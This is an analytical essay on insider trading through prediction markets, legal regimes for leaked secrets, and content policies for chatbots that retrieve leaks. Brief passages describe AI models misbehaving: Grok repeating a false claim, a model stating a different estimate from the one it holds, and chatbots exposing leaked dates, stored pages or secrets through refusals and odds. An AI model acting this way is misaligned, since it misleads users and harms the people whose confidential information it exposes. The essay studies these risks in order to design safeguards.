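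Appeals courts disagree about whether sports contracts are swaps. According to *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026), prosecutors argue that the Maduro contracts "are inherently economic" and would qualify even under the test used by one of those courts, the Sixth Circuit. The argument seems stronger here than for a football match, since removing an oil exporter's president affects business. But many other events also affect business, and it is hard to say which of them the definition would exclude.

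The defence has also said that "all of this information was out there". If so, Van Dyke could have inferred the raid from public facts, much as a model might. Prosecutors reply that the market odds of these events were low at the time. Low odds don't prove that he relied on the secret plan, though knowing the plan would explain why he disagreed with the market.

His lawyers also point out that he never disclosed the operation and so kept his nondisclosure agreements. But someone can misuse a secret by trading on it without telling anyone. Garnett has barred the lawyers from presenting their point to the jury as a defence to insider trading, though she may reconsider if he testifies, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reports.

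### Misappropriation and tips

American insider trading law developed mainly through court decisions about fraud. Under the classical theory, a director who trades the company's shares on inside information deceives its shareholders, to whom the director owes a duty. The theory doesn't cover an outsider such as a bidder's lawyer, who owes no duty to the target's shareholders.

The Supreme Court closed this gap in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner at a law firm that was advising a company on a bid for the food maker Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. The court held that he had defrauded the people who trusted him with the information, a form of fraud called *misappropriation*. Prosecutors are applying the same idea to Van Dyke, who they say used information "he had pledged to keep confidential" for personal profit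 (Fisher, 2026, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*).

People who receive a tip may have made no promise to anyone. They are liable only if the insider broke a duty for personal benefit and they knew or should have known it. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). A former insurance executive had told an analyst, Raymond Dirks, about fraud at the company, and Dirks told his clients, who sold their shares. The court cleared Dirks because the executive had wanted to expose the fraud and had gained nothing personally. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the court confirmed that a gift of information to a relative who trades can count as a personal benefit.

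The banker in the merger example posted anonymously to strangers. Unless the banker gained something by posting, a person who traded on the information might escape liability under *Dirks*. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 14e-3 is stricter about tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from shareholders. The rule covers anyone who trades with reason to know that the information is non-public and came, directly or indirectly, from either company or its advisers, whether or not the leaker benefited.

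### Why these rules fit prediction markets poorly

Mitts and Ofir, writing before the charges against Van Dyke, gave three reasons why existing American law struggles with bets like his.

First, both the classical theory and the misappropriation theory developed around securities, such as shares, and a contract on a military strike is probably not a security.

Second, the rule for commodities is narrower. Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US commodities regulator, dates from 2011 and copies much of the securities rule against fraud. But commodity markets exist partly so that businesses can trade on what they know. A grain company may sell futures because its own harvest looks good, without warning the buyer. According to the description of the charge against Van Dyke in Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets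 Enforcement Strategy* (2026), the government must show that an insider trader knowingly obtained material non-public information in breach of a duty and used it to trade. When Mitts and Ofir wrote, the CFTC had never applied the rule to a prediction market in a contested case, though it had publicised modest fines that the exchange Kalshi had imposed on two of its own users, a political candidate and a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast.

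Finally, wire fraud requires the theft of property. In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), an appeals court held that confidential business information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company that held it. A military plan may have no commercial value to the army, even if a gambler could make a lot of money from it. Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* identifies this as one of the main issues in Van Dyke's failed motion to dismiss.

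His trial could therefore test the second and third objections. An acquittal might not settle either, because the jury might acquit him only because it doubts that he relied on classified information. Mitts and Ofir want the CFTC to adopt a new rule confirming that Rule 180.1 covers soldiers, officials and company insiders who break a duty of confidence.

Britain treats such bets as gambling. In April 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people over bets on the date of the 2024 general election, under a law against cheating that applies even if the bet is not a swap or a security.

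### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several restrictions, and none seems to have become law by early December 2026. Most concern politicians and officials:

- Ritchie Torres's H.R. 7004 would bar federal elected officials, political appointees and congressional staff from trading on prediction markets when they have inside information.
- The Stop Lawmakers from Predicting Act passed a House committee by 5 votes to 4 on 24 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Steil, Hinson pass their Stop Lawmakers from Predicting Act through committee* (2026). It would stop members, their spouses and dependent children from betting on government decisions and political actions.
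- A bipartisan bill from Maggie Goodlander would cover stock trading and prediction-market bets by senior officials, as Dawson (2026), in *New bill aims to ban stock trading and prediction market betting*, reports.

The Senate has already barred senators and their staff from these markets through an internal rule, according to *堵住内幕交易*, 杨's Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

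Mitts and Ofir doubt that H.R. 7004 would have stopped the bets they studied. Soldiers are already subject to other laws, and the bill would not reach foreign nationals or employees who bet on their company's secrets.

The CFTC can also act on the contracts themselves. On 4 December it approved a 90-day review process for contracts involving war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or unlawful activity. After the review, it may block contracts it finds contrary to the public interest (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). Fisher calls the rule a prohibition, but it seems to require the CFTC to decide on each contract. Blocking a war contract on American exchanges would remove one price that a chatbot might repeat, though an offshore exchange could still list the same bet.

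### Republishing a leak in the United States

In 1993 an unknown person illegally recorded a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union. The tape reached Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who played it on air, and the officials sued him. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the First Amendment protected Vopper because he had played no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully, and had broadcast something of public concern.

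The court limited its decision, expressly leaving open whether the same protection would cover trade secrets or "domestic gossip". Two of the six justices in the majority also stressed that the callers had a weaker claim to privacy because one of them had talked about blowing off people's front porches.

A provider whose model finds a leaked strike date on X could similarly argue that it did not cause the leak, that the post was public, and that war is a matter of public concern. The argument would be weaker for a leak about a merger between two freight companies, and much weaker for a private person's medical records.

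It also assumes that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that it is. Even if the output is not the provider's own speech, users may have a right to receive it.

Another American law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects online services from most civil claims over what other people post. It would probably cover a search result that shows the banker's post. It is less clear whether it covers a sentence the model writes, because the service helped create that sentence, and no appeals court seems to have settled the question.

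### Classified documents that are already public

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so a secret can be widely published and still be classified. After WikiLeaks published US diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House budget office told federal employees and contractors to keep protecting such material, but let them read ordinary news reports about the documents.

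Live retrieval makes that distinction hard to apply. An official who asks a chatbot about Iran may get an answer based on a newspaper story, on the leaked document itself, or on both. The official could unknowingly bring classified text onto an unclassified computer.

The order mainly binds people who work for the government or hold clearances, but the Espionage Act can apply to anyone who wilfully passes national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it. The Pentagon's spokesman called The Washington Post's story about Iran a crime, a theory that American courts have never accepted against a newspaper. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence information, so no court ruled on whether the First Amendment protected him. Proving that a provider acted wilfully would be difficult if its staff had never seen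 the answer.

In Britain, section 5 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to people who receive leaked information and pass it on. For defence and intelligence material, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging and that the person knew or had reasonable cause to believe it would be. Repeating what is already widely known may do no further damage. In the *Spycatcher* case of 1988, the House of Lords refused to stop newspapers from reporting a former intelligence officer's memoirs because the book was already on sale abroad.

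Israel relies partly on military censorship, and its journalists often attribute sensitive facts to "foreign reports". A chatbot run from California can give an Israeli user the same facts without anyone submitting them to the censor. No Israeli court seems to have decided whether the chatbot's provider must submit them.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret loses its protection when it becomes generally known. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act requires that the information have value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the UK's regulations have similar tests.

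In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court said that a trade secret published online does not necessarily lose its protection if the publication is sufficiently obscure or brief. The secret in that case, however, had spread widely before the owner could stop it.

A chatbot complicates this test because it can find an obscure copy for anyone who asks. If Corvane's web team exposed a file of customer prices for an hour and a search service stored it, the prices might still be secret soon afterwards, but might not be once chatbots had revealed them in a few thousand answers.

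The American act covers disclosure by someone who knows, or has reason to know, that the secret came from a breach of duty. It can also cover secrets acquired by accident or mistake. A provider that did not know what its model had found would have a good defence at first, but a much weaker one once Corvane had sent it the address of the stored file.

### Inside information in the EU and the UK

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation restricts disclosure as well as trading. Article 10 bars a person who has inside information from disclosing it, except in the normal exercise of a job, profession or duties. The ban also covers outsiders who know, or ought to know, that they have inside information. The UK kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

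Journalists have some protection under Article 21, which requires regulators and courts to take press freedom into account. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted it in 2022, in a case about a Daily Mail journalist who had reported a rumoured bid for the luxury company Hermès. France's regulator had fined him for telling contacts about the story before publication. The court held that advance knowledge of an article about a market rumour can be inside information. A journalist could still tell a source about an article as part of their work, but only if doing so was necessary and proportionate.

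No court has ruled on whether a chatbot's provider can rely on Article 21, or whether a company "possesses" a post that its model fetched and held for a few seconds. The regulation concerns companies and financial instruments, so it would not normally cover the date of a military strike.

The law treats inferences more leniently than leaked information. Under the regulation's preamble, estimates based on publicly available data are not in themselves inside information. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority gives the example of a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and tells a broker to sell shares in the company that owns it. This is legal because anyone on the train could have seen the fire. The flights of Alderby's jet are similar because the public could also observe them.

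### Names protected by a court

Some information remains restricted no matter how many people know it. English courts have banned everyone from revealing the new identities of Jon Venables and Robert Thompson, who murdered a two-year-old in 1993 when they were ten. In 2013 two men received suspended prison sentences for posting pictures said to show Venables and Thompson as adults. English law also gives lifelong anonymity to people who report sexual offences, and no court order is needed.

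American courts have usually protected those who publish leaked information. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned damages against a newspaper for printing a rape victim's name, which it had lawfully obtained from a police report. Israeli courts often issue gag orders on suspects' names, but foreign websites and social media users may still publish the names.

A model that searches the whole web can give a user in London a name that is lawful to publish in New York but banned by a court order in England. A person is generally in contempt of court only if they knew about the order, so a provider that had received a copy would be at much greater risk than one that had not. Courts have not yet decided how thoroughly a provider must block a name that users can ask for in many ways.

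### A user who trades on the answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Corvane on the afternoon of 12 March. It replies that a takeover by the end of the month is 85% likely and cites the newsletter. The model has also read a copy of the banker's post but doesn't mention it. The user buys 500 Corvane shares at $20 each. On 20 March Alderby announces its offer, the shares rise to $26, and the user makes $3,000.

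Whether this is insider trading depends mostly on what the user knew:

| Law | What the user must have known |
|---|---|
| US, ordinary share trading | Knew or should have known that an insider had broken a duty for personal benefit |
| US, tender offer | Had reason to know that the information was non-public and came from an insider |
| EU, and UK civil law | Knew or ought to have known that it was inside information |
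| UK criminal law | Knew that it was inside information and came from an inside source |
| Israel | Knew that they were using inside information that came from an insider |

On these facts, the user is probably safe under all of these rules, because the answer looked like an ordinary forecast and cited only a published newsletter. The result should be similar for a bet on Polymarket, because Rule 180.1 requires intent or recklessness. However, no court seems to have applied that rule to someone who received a tip from a chatbot.

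Now suppose the chatbot had said that the date of 20 March came from an anonymous account, apparently run by a banker on the deal. The user could better judge how reliable the forecast was, but would also have reason to suspect a leak. In the EU and the UK, a regulator could argue that the user ought to have known it was a leak. In the United States, a prosecutor would still have to show that the banker benefited, unless Alderby was making a tender offer. If the user lost such a case, a court could take back the $3,000 profit and add a civil penalty of up to three times that amount, or $9,000.

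The user's best reply would be that anyone could have read the post. American courts have traditionally asked whether news has reached the investing public, and half an hour on an account with few followers hardly meets that test. But the courts developed the test when investors got their news from wire services. If millions of people can ask a chatbot that has retrieved the post, the information may be public in practice even though almost nobody has seen the original. No court seems to have considered this.

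### When the provider learns of the leak

The provider in this case has not traded and owed Alderby no duty. Its main risk comes from disclosure laws, most of which depend on what it knew or should have known. A model's search log may contain the words "I'm a banker on this deal", but no employee has read them. Courts have not decided whether text that a model processed counts as the provider's knowledge.

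Courts may be less hesitant to treat an AI model's answer as the company's own statement. In 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. A leak of true information would raise other questions.

A letter from Alderby's lawyers would remove much of the doubt about what the provider knew. But a letter that identified the post as a genuine leak would also confirm the merger to the provider. If Alderby's shares traded in the EU or the UK, the company might have little time to write one, because it would have to publish the inside information as soon as possible once a rumour was accurate enough to show that the information was no longer confidential.

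## What content policies should require

The law leaves so much open that a chatbot's handling of the banker's post depends mostly on its provider's rules. The leading providers publish detailed rules about people's private information but almost nothing about company and government secrets.

### Current rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids its models from giving out private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". A model may give the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not the mayor's personal one. If someone asks for the home addresses and credit card details of a company's staff, the model should withhold them even if they have already leaked. Neither users nor developers can switch this rule off.

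The rule has an exception for text that the user supplies. A model may turn an uploaded alumni directory into a list of names and phone numbers, because the user already has them. The exception does not cover private information that the model finds by live search or fetches from a link the user provides.

That version dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries of these updates don't mention privacy, but the August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "When will Alderby announce its takeover of Corvane?" has such a premise.

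OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, forbid users from distributing people's private information without authorisation. They contain no rule on leaked company or state secrets, though their ban on infringing intellectual property might cover some trade secrets.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closer to covering the merger, because it bars people from misusing "confidential or proprietary data" or accessing it without permission. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, gives the current version's date as 12 November 2026 on its page *Prohibition on privacy law violations*. But this rule, too, applies to users. Someone who asks an innocent question and receives the banker's date has not broken the rule, and the rule doesn't settle whether Claude should have repeated the date.

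*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) gives Claude general considerations, such as how likely, severe and widespread a harm would be and whether the information is freely available anyway. It also suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Anthropic says it may write separate guidance on weighing search results of differing reliability, and that it won't publish all such guidance. OpenAI likewise warns that its public document may omit details. The models may therefore have instructions about leaks that outsiders can't see.

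Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* include "inaccurate news about ongoing violence" among the outputs to avoid, but have no category for private or confidential information. An accurate leak about an air strike would therefore not break them, though a false report of one could. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from violating other people's privacy rights, with possible exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

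xAI's terms now call the company SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) took effect on 14 August and applies to consumers, developers and businesses. ConductAtlas has recorded a ban on "stalking, doxing, or phishing" in xAI's policy (doxing means publishing someone's private details). An earlier version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* prohibited espionage, hacking and violating a person's privacy. All these clauses restrict what people do with Grok, and none of them covers what Grok should do with a leak it finds.

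Posts on X fall under separate rules. X's *Private Content* (2024) forbids users from posting other people's passwords, home addresses or medical records, or revealing who is behind an anonymous account. It expressly allows "gossip, rumors, accusations, and allegations". This policy would allow the banker's post, and Grok could keep finding it until the banker deleted it.

### How editors handle leaks

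Newspaper editors have made these decisions for much longer, and not always consistently. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. WikiLeaks put the emails online, and the major American newspapers published many stories about them. Some of the emails mattered to voters, such as those showing that party officials had favoured Clinton over Bernie Sanders, after which the party's chair resigned. Much of the rest was gossip. That December The New York Times acknowledged that it and its competitors had in effect become an instrument of Russian intelligence.

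In 2024 hackers working for Iran stole documents from Donald Trump's campaign. Someone using the name "Robert" sent Politico, The New York Times and The Washington Post material that included a 271-page file on the weaknesses of Trump's running mate, JD Vance. All three reported the hack but did not publish the file. Politico said the origin of the documents was more newsworthy than their contents. Critics saw a double standard, since the press had been much less careful with Clinton's secrets.

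Editors may have learned from 2016, but their position was also different. In 2016, WikiLeaks had already published the Democrats' emails, so ignoring them would have kept nothing secret. Nobody had published the Vance file, so the three newsrooms could keep it from the public by doing nothing. That changed on 26 September, when the journalist Ken Klippenstein posted it with Vance's addresses and part of his social security number. X suspended Klippenstein for publishing unredacted private information and blocked links to the article. A chatbot with live search is nearly always in the same position as editors in 2016, because it can find only what somebody has already put online.

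The closest precedent for a leaked strike date is from March 2025. A White House official accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, to a group chat, where Goldberg read that American aircraft would bomb Yemen about two hours later. Goldberg wasn't sure the chat was real, so he waited until the stated time and searched X for news of explosions. He published nothing for nine days after the attack, and his first article left out the times and weapons. He published those details two days later, after officials insisted that nothing in the chat was classified.

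Twitter, now X, tried a blanket rule instead. Its *Rules and policies* index from February 2020 includes a policy on distributing hacked material, introduced in 2018. In October 2020 Twitter used the policy to block links to a New York Post story based on files from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. Within two days, chief executive Jack Dorsey had called the blocking wrong, and Twitter said it would try to add context instead. The policy's page has since disappeared. One problem was that the rule depended on how someone had obtained the files, which outsiders did not yet know. A chatbot that refused all leaked material would have the same problem with every rumour.

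A chatbot's provider has to make most of the decision about whether to repeat a leaked secret in advance, for whole classes of questions, because the chatbot has only a few seconds to answer and can't question anyone. Editors have more time and can call the company, ask a source how they know something, or hold a story for a day.

### Five possible responses

Suppose a user asks when Alderby will announce its takeover, and the search finds copies of the banker's post.

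| Response | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Answer normally | Alderby will announce on 20 March. |
| Show origin and uncertainty | Anonymous posts on X give 20 March. Neither company has confirmed a deal. |
| Withhold specifics | There are unconfirmed rumours of a takeover. This service doesn't repeat dates from anonymous accounts. |
| Delay | The same as above, until a set time has passed or an established news organisation has reported the date. |
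| Refuse | This service doesn't discuss unannounced takeovers. |

The normal answer is hard to defend even if the date is right, because it presents a rumour as fact. The choice is therefore among the other four.

A chatbot can reveal a leaked detail even when it leaves that detail out of its answer. If it has read the post but doesn't mention the 20th, it may still put the chance of a deal this month at 90%. Readers can infer most of the secret from that number without seeing where it came from. To withhold the date, software has to remove the post and its copies before the answering model sees the search results. The estimate then returns to the 35% that the flights, the loan and the cancelled meeting support. TimeSPEC, the forecasting system described earlier, removed most of the later news from its forecasts by checking claims in a similar way. Leaks would be harder to recognise, since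 they don't carry a date that identifies them.

Removing the post before the model reads it also keeps the answer honest. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid creating false impressions, including by selective emphasis, and a model that estimated 90% but wrote 35% would create one. A model that was never given the post can honestly answer 35%, as long as the service tells users what kinds of sources it leaves out.

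A delay works only if the secret is about to become public anyway. A two-hour delay would have covered almost the whole period between the first full download of the UK's Budget forecast and its official publication. It would not help with a typical merger leak, which H/Advisors found comes 72 days before the announcement. Delays also hold back legitimate breaking news, so a provider should apply them only to anonymous posts and stray files.

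Whichever response a provider chooses, a model needs more justification to volunteer a leak than to repeat one on request. Anthropic already holds Claude's uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than behaviour that someone asked for. For example, a user who wants a summary of Alderby's annual results has not asked for the banker's leaked date, so including it would need more justification.

### When a refusal confirms the rumour

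A refusal can itself disclose a secret. Say that the chance of an Alderby deal is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Say also that the chatbot refuses to discuss 90% of real secret deals, because it has found something sensitive, and only 10% of imaginary ones. After a refusal, the odds are

(1/19) × (0.9/0.1) = 9/19, or about 32%

A user can learn more from refusals by asking about several companies. Suppose Alderby is certain to buy one of ten rivals, each equally likely. The user asks about all ten, and the chatbot refuses only the question about Corvane. With the same refusal rates, Corvane is 81 times as likely to be the target as any one of the other nine, so the probability that it is the target is 81/90, or 90%.

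The CIA faced this problem in 1975, when the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of its attempts to stop the press from reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. American agencies still use this "Glomar response", which works only if they also use it when they have nothing to hide.

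For a chatbot, the equivalent is one uniform answer for a whole class of questions, triggered by the question regardless of what the search finds. If the service never repeats dates from anonymous accounts when someone asks about an unannounced merger, and includes the same sentence about this every time, the user learns nothing about Corvane from it. In the calculation above, the two refusal rates become equal, so the chance of a deal stays at 5%.

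Uniform answers are less useful to everyone who asks a harmless question in that class, so they are best for narrow classes in which an honest answer would be worth little anyway. The exact day of a surprise attack is a good example, because public evidence, including market odds, is such a poor guide to it. A chatbot that never names the day withholds very little useful information, unless it has found a leak.

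OpenAI's rule on legal restrictions can lead a model to reveal a secret. When local law makes a model leave something out, OpenAI wants the answer to include the type of information removed and the reason. This protects users from hidden censorship and is usually harmless. But between 2023 and 2025, an English court order barred the press from reporting that an official had leaked a list of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, or that the order existed. A chatbot that explained why it was leaving out the list would have disclosed both the leak and the order.

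Anthropic gives Claude more room, in that Claude should say when it is declining but needn't say why. For secret orders, a provider could post a permanent notice, not tied to any particular answer, that answers in certain countries may omit material for legal reasons. Such a notice is weaker than OpenAI's rule and easier for a government to abuse, so it makes sense only when the order itself is secret.

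### Five criteria

Five questions help in choosing a response:

- How severe is the harm, how soon could it come, and could anyone undo it?
- How specific is the information? "A deal is likely this year" is much less useful to a trader than "20 March".
- How widely has it spread already?
- Do people need it to judge those in power or to protect themselves?
- How much does the model add by combining sources?

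Most of these five questions have precedents. Anthropic lists severity and free availability among its considerations, and X considers what type of information a post contains and whether it is available elsewhere. Goldberg published the story of the Yemen chat before he published its specifics. The five questions don't include whether someone broke a promise, which a chatbot usually can't find out.

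That omission also answers much of the objection that blocking leaks would suppress journalism and whistleblowing. The Washington Post relied on people who described a classified document when it reported that military leaders had warned against prolonging the war with Iran. A chatbot with a rule against leaks would have to withhold that report, even though the Pentagon had responded to it publicly. Under the five criteria, the chatbot can discuss it freely because the public interest is high and the warnings don't reveal where anyone will attack. If the document had included a list of targets, the chatbot could still discuss the warnings and leave out the list.

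Content policies should also protect whistleblowers. When a chatbot shows where a claim came from, it should describe the source, for example as "an anonymous account that claims to work on the deal", without trying to identify the person behind it. X forbids users to reveal the identity of an anonymous user, and Anthropic bars people from unmasking someone in order to harass or harm them. An employer hunting for a leaker might not consider the search harassment, so it would be better to bar chatbots from helping to identify anonymous sources at all. This would sometimes protect malicious leakers too.

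Another objection is that withholding achieves little while the source stays public. How true this is depends on how many people would have found the source without help:

Added misuse = askers × share who would misuse it × share of those who would not have found it otherwise

Suppose 10,000 people ask a question whose answer is a password in an obscure stored page. One in a thousand would misuse it, and 90% of those would not have found it on their own. Answering then leads to 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 9 extra cases of misuse. If the information is in every newspaper and the share who would not have found it on their own is only 1%, answering leads to 0.1 extra cases, so refusing would prevent almost no misuse.

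The numbers are invented, but Lasso's study shows that the last share can be high, since Copilot could open stored pages that people could no longer open. The objection is also weaker when the harm is physical. X may remove a home address that is already public elsewhere, because one more copy can still help a stalker find the person's home.

AI companies already treat combining information about a person as a separate harm. OpenAI bars attempts to aggregate people's private information or profile them without permission, and Anthropic restricts compiling profiles of individuals for sale or disclosure. Neither has a similar rule for organisations, and a general one would be a mistake. Inferring a possible merger from flights and loans is ordinary financial analysis, and reporters use the same methods to uncover fraud. Policies should restrict combining information about organisations only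 when the answer could get people killed, for example by revealing a convoy's route pieced together from photographs and traffic reports. A filter that examines each page separately would miss this, so the provider also has to check the finished answer.

### Applying the criteria

The responses below are judgements. Nobody seems to have tried these policies on a live chatbot and measured what happened.

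| Case | Only anonymous posts or stray files | Established news organisations have reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of a military strike | Withhold the day, time and place | Show origin and uncertainty |
| Merger rumour | Mention the rumour but withhold the date | Show origin and uncertainty |
| Unreleased product | Show origin and uncertainty | Show origin and uncertainty |
| Court-protected name | Refuse | Refuse |
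| Working password | Refuse | Refuse |

The strike is the hardest case because people who live near the targets have the best claim to a warning. Someone in Tehran might want even an unreliable date. But most dates that circulate are wrong, as they were before the strike in February 2026, and a chatbot that passed on every rumour would have repeatedly told people to flee. It can help more dependably without naming a day by reporting official warnings and embassy departures, saying that the risk over the coming weeks is high, and explaining how to find shelter. Anthropic already requires Claude to offer basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, whatever a business customer's instructions.

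The same policy has to cover market odds, or chatbots will reveal the date of a strike by quoting them. A chatbot can quote the odds of a strike "by 31 March" because the timing is vague enough. But it should treat the prices of contracts on single days like anonymous posts, since someone who knows the day can make the most money on those contracts. Researchers could still use developer tools to test whether models can predict dates.

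In the merger case, the main danger is that insiders profit at other investors' expense. Nobody is likely to be physically hurt, and investors have a fair claim to know that a rumour is moving the price of shares they own. The date is most useful to someone who wants to trade before the announcement. Describing the source also warns honest users that they may be looking at inside information, so they can choose not to trade. Anthropic requires businesses that use Claude for personalised investment recommendations to have a qualified person review them first, and this rule may apply if the user goes on to ask whether to buy Corvane shares.

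Suppose the unreleased product is a camera due out in the autumn, and a factory worker has photographed it. The manufacturer may lose some sales of its current model, but buyers can decide whether to wait for the new one. Technology journalists routinely publish such pictures, so a chatbot that refused to discuss them would annoy its users and protect almost nobody. It should still not share stolen design files, because competitors can use those in ways they can't use a photograph.

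A court-protected name calls for the opposite treatment. Revealing it can cause permanent harm, even death, and a court has already weighed the public interest. Partial answers are dangerous too. If one newspaper gives a person's job and another gives the town, readers can work out the name, which British editors call "jigsaw identification". A user can try the same thing on a chatbot with a series of small questions. Anthropic suggests that thinking of answers as policies helps with users who split up a harmful task in this way. Here the policy should cover hints as well as the name and apply to every question about who a protected person is, even when the search finds nothing.

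Where a gag order should apply is more debatable. If disclosure could get someone killed, a provider should withhold the name worldwide, since an attacker in London can easily appear to be in New York. For less dangerous secrets, the provider should follow the law of the user's country, because applying every country's gag orders worldwide would let the most restrictive government decide what everyone may read.

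Passwords are the easiest case. A password is useful only to its owner and to people who want to break in, and harm can follow quickly. When Dragos planted working keys in AI prompts, attackers tried some of them within hours. The chatbot can't check whether a password still works, because trying it would be a break-in, so it should assume that every password does. It can still say that a company has exposed its passwords, without repeating them, because customers may urgently need to know.

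### Duties on provenance

A provider should keep records that let other people check its answers, whatever it decides to withhold. The case for each duty depends partly on evidence and partly on judgement.

| Duty | Evidence for it | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep search logs and the text of retrieved pages | Without them, nobody can run the model again on the same material | How long to keep them |
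| Date and label unconfirmed sources | Labels sharply reduced false certainty in tests | Which sources need a label |
| Disclose market odds as an input | Small markets are cheap to move, and deadlines are easy to confuse | How prominent the notice should be |
| Give evaluators access | Outsiders' repeat searches return different pages | Whom to admit, and on what terms |
| Accept reports from owners of exposed secrets | Stored copies outlast the originals | How to reject abusive requests |

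Providers should keep the logs long enough for the facts to become public. Merger leaks tend to come so early that a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days may no longer have them when someone asks where its chatbot got the information. Six months seems a reasonable minimum, though any figure is a compromise with users' privacy. The provider could store the retrieved pages separately from the user's name and account, since an auditor needs the question and the pages but rarely the user's identity.

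Logs also create a new collection of secrets. Dragos's bait exposed break-ins at three AI providers, so intruders might well reach the logs of everything chatbots have retrieved. Software should remove passwords and keys before saving a page. This hardly hinders auditors, because forecasts seldom depend on passwords.

A useful label gives the date the claim first appeared and the date the model searched. For the Corvane rumour it might read: "First found in an anonymous post on X, 12 March, 9.10. No confirmation from either company as of 4 p.m." The label has to stay attached to the claim when one model passes its notes to another, because Jiao and colleagues found that warnings disappeared at that step. Models also tend to accept wrong labels, so the label should read "origin unknown" if the software can't determine where a claim came from.

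An answer that uses market odds should give the exchange, the exact contract and deadline, the time of the price, and roughly how much money has been traded. For example, "Traders give the deal a 45% chance" would become "45 cents on Polymarket at 1.10 p.m., for an announcement by 31 March, with $12,000 traded". The user can then see that a single buyer could have set the price. The answer should also disclose any payment from the exchange. These details don't reveal whether an insider moved the price, but they stop the chatbot from presenting the odds as its own judgement. An evaluator could check that the disclosure is complete by removing the odds and seeing whether the forecast changes.

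Evaluators need explicit permission as well as data, because current rules could prohibit some useful tests. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic bars people from using its products to seed AI systems' sources with content that misrepresents its origin. This is a good rule, meant to stop propagandists from building networks of fake websites that appear to corroborate one another. But a researcher who used Claude to write websites about invented companies, to trace how chatbots pick up rumours, might also break it. Anthropic exempts authorised security research from its rules on surveillance, and a similar exemption here would let researchers plant harmless markers.

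Providers already accept some reports. Google offers tools for requesting content removal, Anthropic has an email address and a feedback button for harmful outputs, and X may require a report from the owner of the private information or from a lawyer before it acts. A company that has exposed a file by mistake needs a faster process. The Budget forecast appeared in a news alert six minutes after the first full download, but Microsoft took up to two weeks to remove the public links to the pages that Lasso had found.

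Reporting a leak can also confirm the secret, as a letter from Alderby's lawyers would. The form should therefore require only the file's address and proof that the sender controls the site it came from, not a statement about whether the contents are true. The provider could immediately block the file for a few days and review the request afterwards.

Companies would be tempted to use this form to suppress embarrassing news. To prevent that, the form should cover passwords, personal records and files from the sender's own site, and never news reports, commentary or rumours. The provider should publish a list of its removals after a delay, so that journalists can look for abuse. Under these limits, Corvane could get its exposed draft press release blocked, but neither company could get the forum rumour removed.

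The block also has to reach every stored copy, since chatbots and content delivery networks may keep serving a file after its owner has removed it. A provider that buys its search results from another company should pass the report to that company, then check that the secret is gone by asking its own chatbot for it.
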